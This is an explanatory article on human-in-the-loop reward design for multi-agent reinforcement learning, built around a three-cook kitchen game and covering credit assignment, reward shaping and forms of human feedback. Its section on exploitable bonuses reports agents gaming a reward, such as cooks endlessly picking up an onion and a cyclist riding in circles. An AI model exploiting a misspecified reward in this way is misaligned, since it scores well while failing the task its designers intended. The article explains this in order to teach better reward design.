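# Human-in-the-loop reward design for multi-agent reinforcement learning

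## How several agents learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in the same environment, such as a fleet of warehouse robots or a simulated football team. Engineers normally write the function that calculates the reward. In human-in-the-loop reward design, people watch what the agents do and offer comparisons, judgements or advice, which software turns into part or all of the reward.

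### A kitchen with three cooks

A small cooking game is a convenient example because researchers have used it in several of this field's experiments. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a set of grid kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. Cooks chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and carry the plate to a square marked with a star. This takes several kinds of coordination. Cooks save time by splitting up jobs that one of them can do alone, but they have to work together if only one can reach the tomatoes and only another can reach the knife. They must also keep out of each other's way.

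In *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Tan and Amato (2022) turned this into a task for three learning agents. Their kitchen is a 7-by-7 grid with one tomato, one lettuce, one onion, two plates, two cutting boards and one delivery square. At each time step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, and it picks up, puts down or chops things by moving against the square that holds them. Chopping a vegetable takes three time steps, and only chopped vegetables can go on a plate. The agents start without the recipe and have to discover it through the reward. An episode (one attempt at the task) ends when the team delivers the right salad or after 200 time steps.

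The team receives +10 for each vegetable it chops, +200 for delivering the correct salad, −5 for delivering anything else and −0.1 for every time step. These make up the task reward, which defines success and is used to score the result. A team that stands still for the whole episode ends on −20, and one that chops all three vegetables but never delivers them ends on +10.

The kitchen has three layouts: A is open, B has a dividing wall that forces cooks on either side to pass things across, and C has less floor space than A. Making a salad takes a long sequence of single steps, so Xiao and colleagues also gave their agents macro-actions, ready-made routines such as "get the tomato" or "go to cutting board 1". Agents restricted to single steps began to learn but did poorly, while agents with macro-actions learned to make the salad.

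Later papers use this kitchen with small changes. *Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the same +200 for a right delivery and −5 for a wrong one, and *ToMacVF* (2025) keeps the same +10 and +200. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adds human advice to the game, gives the penalty for a wrong delivery as −50 in the main text and −5 in the appendix. Scores from different papers are therefore not always on exactly the same scale.

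### States, policies and returns

The state is a full description of the kitchen at one moment: where each cook and item is, and how far each vegetable has been chopped. Each agent picks an action, and the three actions together form the joint action, which determines how the kitchen changes. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and outputs a probability for each available action.

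The standard mathematical model of this situation is the Markov game, which Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought into reinforcement learning from game theory. A Markov game consists of

- a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
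- a reward function for each agent, which also depends on the state and the joint action;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

An agent's return is the sum of its discounted rewards over an episode. What the agent tries to maximise is the return it can expect on average:

$$J^i(\pi^i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^i_t \;\middle|\; \pi^i, \pi^{-i}\right]$$

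Here $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent *i* at time step *t*, $\pi^i$ is its policy, and $\pi^{-i}$ denotes the policies of all other agents. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the environment and in the agents' choices.

Discounting gives the agents an incentive to deliver sooner. With γ = 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues used, a salad delivered at time step 60 adds about 109 to the return, and the same salad at time step 120 adds about 60.

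Most of the difficulty comes from the term $\pi^{-i}$. Training a cook adjusts only that cook's policy, but the cook's return depends on the policies of all three cooks. A cook that fetches a plate promptly gets no reward for it if nobody has chopped a vegetable.

### What each agent sees, and whose reward it is

Each agent in the kitchen sees only part of the state, which is called partial observation. It observes the 5 by 5 square of cells centred on itself, at most 25 of the 49 cells, so it may not know that a teammate across the room has already picked up the onion. An agent does better under partial observation if its policy depends on what it has seen and done so far as well as on what it sees now, so many designs include a network with some memory.

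Rewards can be shared or individual. In the kitchen, all three cooks receive the same reward at each time step, so the task is fully cooperative, and whatever raises one agent's return raises everyone's. If each cook instead earned the +10 only for vegetables it had chopped itself, all three would still gain from a delivered salad, but they would also compete for the two cutting boards. Settings where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict are called mixed-motive. In fully competitive games, one side's gain is the other's loss, as in the two-player soccer game on which Littman tested his learning method.

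### Nash equilibrium

Successful training is harder to define with several agents, because each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. The usual reference point is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

Two cooks stand on opposite sides of the wall in layout B. The left cook can pass vegetables across or work alone, and the right cook can wait at the counter to receive them or work alone. The table shows their shared reward, with numbers made up for illustration.

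| | Right cook waits | Right cook works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Left cook passes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Left cook works alone** | 0 | 2 |

Passing and waiting is a Nash equilibrium, since either cook would lose reward by switching alone. Both cooks working alone is also a Nash equilibrium. If only the left cook starts passing, or only the right cook starts waiting, the reward falls from 2 to 0. Both would have to change at once to reach 10, and agents that each improve their own policy may never do so.

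This happened in another experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who trained two simulated robots to push boxes. The robots shared a reward of +300 for getting a big box to the goal, which took both of them, and +20 for a small box, which one could push. They received a penalty of −10 whenever one robot pushed at the big box alone. Robots that learned separately settled on the small boxes to avoid the penalty. A single learner controlling both robots came close to the best possible result.

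A proof that a method reaches a Nash equilibrium is useful, but it does not guarantee that the agents will work well as a team. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for agents that learn from judgements about their individual behaviour. It means that no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour, but it would still allow both cooks in the table to keep working alone forever.

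### Why each agent's learning changes the others' problem

The same table shows how the left cook's best action can change as the right cook trains. Let *p* be the probability that the right cook waits at the counter. On average, passing earns the left cook 10*p* and working alone earns 2(1 − *p*), so passing is better whenever *p* is above one sixth. Early in training the right cook might wait half the time, which makes passing worth 5 and working alone worth 1. If training then reduces its waiting to one time in ten, passing is worth 1 and working alone 1.8. Only the right cook's behavior has changed, but the left cook now does better working alone, while its earlier experience still favors passing.

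Researchers call an environment non-stationary when its behaviour shifts over time like this. Single-agent reinforcement learning theory assumes a stationary environment, which, as Littman pointed out, rules out a second agent that is also adapting. Without that assumption, the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) add in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that an agent cannot always tell chance events in the environment from a teammate trying something out. In reward design, giving one cook a new reward therefore also changes the task facing the other two, even if their own rewards stay the same.

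A single program could control all the cooks to avoid this problem, but the number of joint actions multiplies with each added cook. With three cooks, five single-step actions each make 125 combinations, and the 15 macro-actions that Xiao and colleagues allowed make 3,375. The program would also need every cook's observations at every moment of play, and communication between real robots is often too unreliable for that.

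### Three learning algorithms

A common compromise is central training with separate execution. Training usually takes place in simulation, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

Two common algorithms in this field build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method for single agents. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, a second network that predicts the expected return. PPO makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic predicted, and it limits, or "clips", each update so that the policy doesn't change too much at once.

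**IPPO** (independent PPO) runs PPO separately for each agent. Each critic uses only its own agent's observations and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO did surprisingly well despite non-stationarity. They suspect that clipping is the reason, since IPPO did poorly on all six maps where they tested it without clipping.

**MAPPO** (multi-agent PPO) keeps the separate policies but gives the critic information about the whole environment. The agents need the critic only during training, so they can still act separately afterwards. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that both algorithms should be standard baselines.

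In *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), each agent estimates the value of each of its own actions, and a further network mixes these individual values $Q_a$ into a team value $Q_{tot}$. The mixing must satisfy $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_a \ge 0$, so a higher individual value never lowers the team value. The agents can therefore find the joint action with the highest team value by each picking their own best action, without searching through all the combinations.

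Because of that rule, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate is doing at the same time. The two cooks at the wall face such a task, since passing is better than working alone if the other cook waits and worse otherwise.

It is hard to say which of IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX is strongest, and results have depended a good deal on tuning. On one difficult StarCraft map, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared a win rate of 80% for IPPO with a published figure of 0% for MAPPO. Yu and colleagues later reported 98% or more for both on the same map, and 84% for QMIX. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes IPPO and MAPPO as typically performing about equally well. A low score for one of these algorithms may therefore reflect its settings as much as the algorithm itself.

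### Other test environments

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, in a battle against the built-in AI of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The usual measure is the share of battles won. Some maps are easy, while on others the team is outnumbered. On a map where the team's 27 marines face 30, Yu and colleagues measured win rates of about 94% for the better of two MAPPO versions, 70% for IPPO and 39% for QMIX.

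The particle worlds are much simpler. Agents are discs moving on a flat surface. In typical tasks, they spread out to cover landmarks, or one agent tells another which landmark to go to. The simulations run quickly, so they suit early tests of an idea.

Google Research Football simulates matches with realistic ball movement. Some experiments use short scenarios such as a corner or a counter-attack. Wang and colleagues used a five-a-side match of 3,000 time steps, in which each player chooses among 19 actions such as passing, sprinting and tackling.

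### Where people come in

In reward design, "human in the loop" means that people supply or revise the reward signal but do not steer the agents move by move. More broadly, the term can describe many arrangements, including a person taking over the controls when a robot gets into trouble.

In the kitchen experiments of Wang and colleagues, people influence training only occasionally and indirectly. Training runs for 5,000 episodes, up to a million time steps, and then pauses. A person watches rollouts, which are recorded runs of the agents under their current policies, and comments on them in ordinary language. Software converts the comments into changes to the reward, and training resumes. This happens at most five times. The changes can differ between agents, so agents that share one task reward may spend much of their training with different rewards.

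In other designs, people compare two recorded stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. The judge need not be a person; Mu and colleagues point out that the "teachers" in their method can be automated scripts or simple rules. Using simulated teachers makes experiments cheap to run but shows little about how well real people would do the job.

Whoever gives the feedback, the agents still have to learn how to act on it. If a person says that the red cook should be the one to get the onion, the red cook's reward changes so that being near the onion is worth more. The cook does not head for the onion immediately, but learns by trial and error over the next few thousand episodes how to get there without blocking the other two cooks.

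## Why rewards for several agents are hard to write by hand

An engineer who writes rewards for a team faces four problems. Success may come too rarely for the agents to learn from it. A shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it. Extra rewards meant to help can teach the wrong behaviour. Finally, some goals have no obvious formula. Researchers have developed remedies for the first three problems, but each remedy still requires input from the designer.

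### Success that comes too rarely

Suppose the only reward in the kitchen were +200 for a correct salad. A sparse reward like this is easy to write because the engineer doesn't have to specify how to make the salad. But untrained cooks act almost at random and hardly ever receive it. If each of the three cooks did its part in one episode out of 100, independently of the others, all three would do their parts in the same episode about once in a million episodes. A training run of 5,000 episodes would almost certainly contain no success. A single cook with the same one-in-100 chance of finishing a task alone would succeed about 50 times in a run of that length.

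Abboud and Gal (2026) argue in *ARMS* that non-stationarity makes sparse rewards a much bigger problem with several learners. By the time the agents produce a second salad, the policies that produced the first may have changed. Xiao and colleagues gave +10 for each chopped vegetable, which makes the reward signal far more frequent but also builds in the engineer's knowledge that chopping leads to salad.

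### Who earned the reward

Even a frequent reward doesn't show which actions or agents produced it. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) separates two meanings of credit assignment: dividing a reward among an agent's earlier actions, and dividing a team's reward among its members. In the kitchen, the learning algorithm has to do both. When the team serves a salad at time step 90, the algorithm has to credit the chopping at step 40 and give no credit to the cook who spent the episode in a corner.

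With a shared reward, the idle cook receives the same +200 as the others, so training can make idleness more likely. Training can also reinforce mistakes this way. *GeoDisaster* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents that analyse disasters, points out that an agent that breaks its own obligations still gets a positive update if its teammates make up for it.

Rewarding agents only for their own results discourages idleness but can make them work against each other. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) showed this with 100 agents that each choose one of five sections of a beach. A section with *x* visitors produces a reward of $x e^{-x/7}$, which is highest, at about 2.58, when seven agents are there. With 100 agents, the beach's total reward is highest when 72 crowd into one section and seven go to each of the other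 four. The crowded section produces only 0.002. If each agent receives the reward of its own section, any agent in the crowd can raise its reward to 2.55 by moving to a quiet section, although the move lowers the beach's total. In the simplest version of the experiment, agents with these local rewards did poorly, and agents that all received the beach's total did significantly better.

### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

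Agents did better still with difference rewards, which compare what happened with what would have happened without one agent's contribution. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, give the formula as

$$D^i = R(s, a) - R(s, \langle a^{-i}, c^i \rangle)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the team's reward for joint action *a* in state *s*. The second term keeps the other agents' actions $a^{-i}$ but replaces agent *i*'s action with a default action $c^i$. Agent *i*'s choice of action does not affect this term, so any action that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward.

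On the beach, an agent in the crowd of 72 has a difference reward of about −0.0003. If it moved to a quiet section, its reward would fall to −0.024, so it does better by staying.

In the kitchen, we take "stay put" as the default action. At one time step the red cook finishes chopping the onion, the blue cook walks towards a plate and the green cook stands idle. The team receives 10 − 0.1 = 9.9.

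| Cook | Team reward | Team reward if this cook had stayed put | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, chopping | 9.9 | −0.1 | 10 |
| Blue, fetching a plate | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Green, idle | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |

The red cook gets credit and the idle cook gets none, but the blue cook, whose plate will matter later, also gets none. If blue leaves the plate on a counter and red delivers the salad, blue's difference reward is zero at that step too. This simple form of the difference reward identifies who caused an immediate reward but does not credit actions whose effects come later.

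The calculation also requires the complete reward formula, or a simulator that can return to the same state and try the default action instead. If the default action is "stay put", a cook that stands still always gets exactly zero, even while it blocks the way to the delivery square. Instead of using a default, the calculation can average over the actions that the agent's current policy might have chosen. Castellini and colleagues used this version, and trained a network to predict the reward where the formula was unknown. Their methods could significantly outperform other policy-gradient methods, especially with more agents.

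Counterfactual baselines extend the comparison to later rewards. A method called COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients) trains a central critic to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return that the team can expect after joint action *a*. It then calculates an advantage for each agent:

$$A^i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid s)\, Q(s, \langle a^{-i}, b \rangle)$$

The sum is the baseline, which averages the critic's estimates over every action *b* that agent *i* could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take it. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 60 if the blue cook fetches the plate and 40 if the cook stays put, and the cook fetches the plate a quarter of the time. The baseline is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 45. Fetching has an advantage of +15 and staying put has an advantage of −5, so the cook gets credit for fetching the plate before anyone delivers a salad.

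This works only if the critic's estimates are good. Castellini and colleagues describe them as hard to learn, partly because each estimate depends on other estimates that are still changing and partly because the number of joint actions grows quickly as agents are added. They consider the approach difficult to apply with more than a few agents.

Difference rewards can also add up to more than the team's reward. If two cooks at the wall earn 10 together and nothing when either is missing, each has a difference reward of 10. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. They give each cook 5. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies Shapley values to teams of language-model agents, alongside a reward for overall success.

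### Bonuses that agents exploit

Suppose the cooks rarely get as far as chopping, so the engineer adds a shaping reward of +10 for any cook that picks up the onion. Picking it up and putting it down take one time step each, so a 200-step episode allows 100 pick-ups. If the three cooks stand around the onion and take equal turns, each collects about 333 in bonuses, or 313 after the time penalty. A team that delivers the salad in 100 steps earns 220 per cook, plus one bonus of 10 for whoever carried the onion. The cooks therefore earn more by repeatedly picking up the onion than by making the salad.

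The engineer could give each cook the bonus only once. That would stop the endless loop, but all three cooks would still have a reason to visit the onion, even though the tomato and lettuce also need attention.

Single agents also exploit bonuses. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded for riding towards a goal but did not penalize for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles.

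### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus. Their remedy starts with a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, higher if the state seems closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is the discounted change in potential:

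$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 10 while a cook holds the onion and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the onion earns 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9. Putting it down one step later earns −10, which is discounted to −9.9 at the time of the pick-up, so the two actions together earn nothing. The designer should also raise the potential to, say, 20 when the onion reaches a cutting board, or the cook would be penalized for putting it down there.

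The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Each state's potential counts once as a gain when the agents enter the state and once as an equal loss when they leave it. Only the potential of the starting state remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best.

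*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended this argument to several agents. If the other cooks' policies stay fixed, shaping changes the red cook's return by the same constant whatever it does, so its best response does not change. The same holds for each of the other cooks, so the Nash equilibria stay the same however many agents receive shaping rewards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds a proof that shaping rewards of any other form can change the equilibria in at least some games.

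The agents may still end up at a different equilibrium, because shaping changes what they try along the way. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a game for two agents. The first agent chooses either a safe route worth +9 or a risky one, on which both agents earn +10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. The experiment had 100 runs for each kind of shaping:

- Without shaping, agents ended up coordinating for +10 about 72% of the time.
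- With a potential that favoured coordination, they did so 100% of the time.
- With a potential that favoured picking different actions, they never did, and settled for the safe +9.
- With a bonus of 30 for picking different actions, which was not potential-based, they learned to do exactly that and scored −10 at the real task.

The agents thus lost one point with a poor potential but learned to fail with the ordinary bonus. The two cooks at the wall could still get stuck working alone under potential-based shaping, since working alone is an equilibrium with or without it.

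The guarantee holds only if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the learning algorithm, although *SAT-MARL* (2020) used two different factors, 1.0 and 0.95, and found that the mismatch had a negligible effect in practice. Devlin and colleagues note that the potential must also return to zero when an episode ends. Otherwise, a cook still holding the onion at the final time step, 200, would keep its shaping reward of 9.9.

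The potential may change during training, which matters if people revise their advice as they watch. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), showed that such changes leave the equilibria unchanged, provided that the gain on entering a state and the loss on leaving it both use the state's potential at entry. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this result to add scores for each agent's contribution. It derives these scores from comparisons and updates them during training.

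Somebody still has to know which states are promising. For the beach problem, Devlin and colleagues handwrote a potential that guided each agent toward a particular section. They also tried a potential computed automatically from what the total reward would be without that agent. The automatic version did significantly better than no shaping, but the handwritten one did better still. Combining the handwritten potential with difference rewards worked best, and the agents learned 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone.

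### Learning a reward for each agent

Instead of writing individual rewards, the designer can have the computer learn them. LIIR, a method from 2019, gives each agent an extra "intrinsic" reward from a neural network. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting return as

$$R^{\text{proxy}}_{i,t} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \gamma^l \left(r^{\text{ex}}_{t+l} + \lambda\, r^{\text{in}}_{i,t+l}\right)$$

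where $r^{\text{ex}}$ is the team's task reward, $r^{\text{in}}_i$ is the learned reward of agent *i* and λ sets the balance between them. LIIR alternates between two updates. Each agent adjusts its policy to increase the combined return, and the algorithm then adjusts the intrinsic rewards so that these policy changes increase the task reward. If rewarding the blue cook for fetching plates leads to more salads, that reward grows. Before the team has delivered anything, though, there is little to learn from.

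IRAT (2022) starts from individual rewards that the designer has already written. It trains two policies for each agent, one on the individual reward and one on the team reward, and limits how much they can differ. The individual policy learns quickly from frequent rewards and helps the team policy explore. Because the team policy still optimizes the team reward, it offers some protection if an individual reward is misleading.

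LIGHT, a method by Wu and colleagues, builds in what they call human expertise, meaning rules that they extracted from recorded play with decision trees and then selected for agreement with human knowledge. Under one *StarCraft* rule, a unit should move if its health is below 15 or it cannot attack. An agent's intrinsic reward rises as its preferences among actions get closer to those in the rules. In tests on small *StarCraft* maps with sparse rewards, LIGHT did better than LIIR, QMIX and three other methods, and it did worse when random preferences replaced the rules. However, nobody supplied advice during training. LIGHT's reward is also not potential-based, so it lacks the guarantee against changing the task.

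Abboud and Gal's method, ARMS, ranks recorded runs by their sparse task reward and trains a network to score them in the same order. The agents then learn from the network's more frequent rewards instead of the original ones. Abboud and Gal prove that, in environments without randomness, this replacement preserves the equilibria if both rewards rank every possible run in the same order. In grid mazes, ARMS helped agents learn from fewer attempts, but when the agents explored too little, the learned reward could reinforce moving back and forth.

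| Method | What the designer still has to supply |
|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | A judgement of which states are closer to success |
| Difference rewards | The reward formula, a resettable simulator or enough data to predict the reward; sometimes a default action |
| Counterfactual baseline (COMA) | A task reward, and access to the full state and all actions in training |
| LIIR | A task reward that the team sometimes earns, and the weight λ |
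| IRAT | A task reward and an individual reward for each agent |
| LIGHT | Recordings of earlier play, and a choice of rules |
| ARMS | A task reward that already separates better runs from worse ones |

### Aims that resist a formula

Potential-based shaping leaves the task reward's standard of success unchanged, and every other method in the table uses the task reward as its standard. But some aims are hard to put into a task reward at all. Mu and colleagues give "fluid teamwork" and "graceful motion" as examples.

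Two kitchen teams that deliver a salad at time step 80 both score 222, even if the cooks on one team kept bumping into each other and the other team worked smoothly. An engineer could subtract a point for every collision, but the cooks might respond by keeping apart and never passing anything. A bonus for handing over ingredients would encourage them to pass the same tomato back and forth, and a penalty for standing still would make them pace around. Each measure usually goes along with good teamwork, but agents that are trying to maximise it can score well without working well together.

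A formula also has to weigh these things against each other, for example by setting whether avoiding one collision is worth a delay of five time steps or 50. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes a debate over whether a single number can represent such goals. Some researchers prefer to keep several separate rewards, which keeps the trade-off visible, but someone still has to settle it. This is harder when agents have different jobs. Mu and colleagues give the example of mobile robots that explore an area while stationary ones guard key places, where a poor balance between the two rewards can make the whole design fragile.

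### How people write rewards in practice

Many researchers never face these choices because most work uses established benchmarks that come with a reward (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). People who do write their own rewards mostly use trial and error. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*).

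Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, design a reward for a single agent. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the goal is to spend as many of 200 time steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

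In 53% of cases, the final reward failed to encode the task: the best policy under it did worse than the best policy for the real goal in at least one layout. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these values, the agent's best policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, because it collects 0.3 at almost every step while hungry, and walking to the food risks the −1.

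Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, ranking how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The onion bonus contains the same mistake, since picking up an onion is good to do once.

Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test of 5,196 reward functions, the rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). A comparison of multi-agent algorithms could likewise be unfair if someone tuned the reward with only one of them.

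The study covers only single agents on one simple task, so it cannot show how often people get rewards for teams wrong. Adding teammates seems unlikely to make rewards easier to write.

### Would better learning algorithms be enough?

Better learning algorithms can make careful reward design somewhat less important when rewards are sparse. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 97% of participants added shaping, even though any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain measure of success. Better credit assignment likewise reduces the need to write a separate reward for each agent.

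However, these improvements only help agents pursue the reward they have. Difference rewards applied to the onion bonus give a credit of exactly 10 to the cook that picks up the onion and none to the others. This divides the bonus correctly, but the bonus still rewards the wrong thing. With a stronger algorithm, the agents would also learn sooner that passing the onion around earns 313 and making a salad only about 220.

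DeepMind (2020), in an article on agents that exploit loopholes in their instructions, attributes this behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Measured by their reward, the cooks with the onion have done well. The reward doesn't contain the information needed to find the mistake, but a person who watches a rollout can supply it by noticing that the cooks aren't making a salad.

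## What people without technical training can be asked for

The form of a person's feedback determines how much they need to know to give it and how much the learning algorithm learns from it. A failure in a kitchen task illustrates the differences between forms. By time step 60, the cooks have chopped all three vegetables. The blue cook then picks up a plate, carries it into a corner and stands there until the episode ends at time step 200. Meanwhile, the red and green cooks wait at the cutting boards, and the team scores +10.

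| Form of feedback | What a person watching might do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or disapproval | Press "bad" while the blue cook stands in the corner | Whether the problem is the corner, the waiting or the plate |
| Rating | Give the rollout 2 out of 5 | Which cook and which moment lowered the rating |
| Comparison | Prefer another rollout, in which the plate reaches the cutting boards | Which of the many differences between the rollouts mattered |
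| Demonstration | Take control of the blue cook, fill the plate and deliver it | Which of the steps were necessary |
| Correction | At time step 65, tell the blue cook to move towards the cutting boards instead | What the cook should do after that |
| Progress towards a goal | Choose a picture of the plate beside the boards as closer to a delivered salad than a picture of the plate in the corner | Who should move the plate, and how |
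| Free language | Write "Blue should take the plate to the chopped vegetables" | How much reward this should be worth |

A person can approve, rate or compare agents' behavior without knowing how to fix it, but has to know a fix to give a demonstration or correction.

### Approval and disapproval

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches the agent live and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not factor in signals it might receive for later actions, on the assumption that the person has already considered the current action's consequences. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads each signal over the actions from roughly the preceding second.

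The trainer has to recognise good play but doesn't have to explain it or be able to do it. Knox and Stone (2008) tested this on *Tetris* in *TAMER*. Their agents cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game and learned about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) gave written instructions to people from outside computer science, who practised for about 10 minutes and then trained an agent for about 15. They found that lay users could train agents in both domains tested.

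One problem is that people praise an agent less once it has learned a task. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) showed that people's signals depend on how the agent currently behaves. Once the blue cook reliably brings the plate, the trainer stops pressing "good". An algorithm that treats the signals as a reward may count this silence as a lower reward, and the cook may forget what it has learned.

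MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to avoid this. COACH treats each signal as an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write the update to the policy as

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[f_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

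where the feedback $f_t$ is 1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 for silence. Approval makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

People may not mean their signals this way, though. A trainer might judge whether the action was the right one, how good its immediate result was, or whether it improved on earlier behaviour. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform poorly under all three kinds of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges under each.

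Arumugam and colleagues trained agents in *Minecraft* with an extended version of COACH and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. The agents always took the most probable action under their current policy, because trainers found it hard to judge an agent that kept trying random actions.

Live feedback suits short training runs like these. The original COACH experiments ran at about 30 time steps per second. At that speed, a person would need over nine hours to watch the million time steps of a full training run in the kitchen, and each 200-step episode would last under seven seconds.

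### Ratings and comparisons

A person can rate a recorded clip without reacting quickly, but has to use the scale consistently. Someone who gives an early, clumsy rollout 4 out of 5 has little room to give higher ratings when the cooks improve. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, point out that a common training method treats ratings as unrelated categories, although a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. Their method, which treats ratings as both categories and points on a scale, usually did better. However, they generated all the ratings from known rewards, so their experiments could not show how consistently people rate.

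In a comparison, a person picks the better of two clips and doesn't need a rating scale. A reward model then learns to give higher total reward to the clips people prefer. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, note that comparing can take less time than rating and less expertise than demonstrating. However, each answer contains very little information, so the software may need hundreds or thousands of them. Early in training, both clips may also show the cooks wandering about, leaving the person no good reason to choose either.

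### Demonstrations, corrections and free language

Demonstrations contain far more information, but the person must be able to do the task and have the controls for it. A team makes this harder. One person can steer the blue cook, but demonstrating good teamwork requires three people or one person who controls all three cooks.

With a correction, the person only has to know in which direction to change an action, as in "more to the left". Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, compared how many labels different forms of feedback required. They simulated a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions:

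- Demonstrations required 50 to 100 labels.
- Corrections required 350 to 500.
- Good-or-bad scores required almost ten times as many labels as corrections.

In a simulated billiards game, corrections worked about as well as demonstrations, and scores required five times as many labels. Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons, and a person gave feedback only for the final test on a real robot. The figures therefore indicate how much information each form of feedback contains, but not how tiring it is for a person to give.

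In the kitchen, people correct a cook by naming a better action, because a cook with five possible moves can't go "a bit more" to the left. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a user study by Krening and Feigh in which such advice took less training time than criticism, worked better and gave people a better experience. A correction that is sensible for one cook can still cause trouble, for instance by sending the blue cook along a path that the green cook is using.

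Free-form language lets a person say in one sentence which agent went wrong, when, and what it should do instead. The person only has to describe what they saw, but software must then convert this into a reward, and people often leave out details it needs. For example, "Blue should help more" does not specify what counts as helping or when the blue cook has helped enough.

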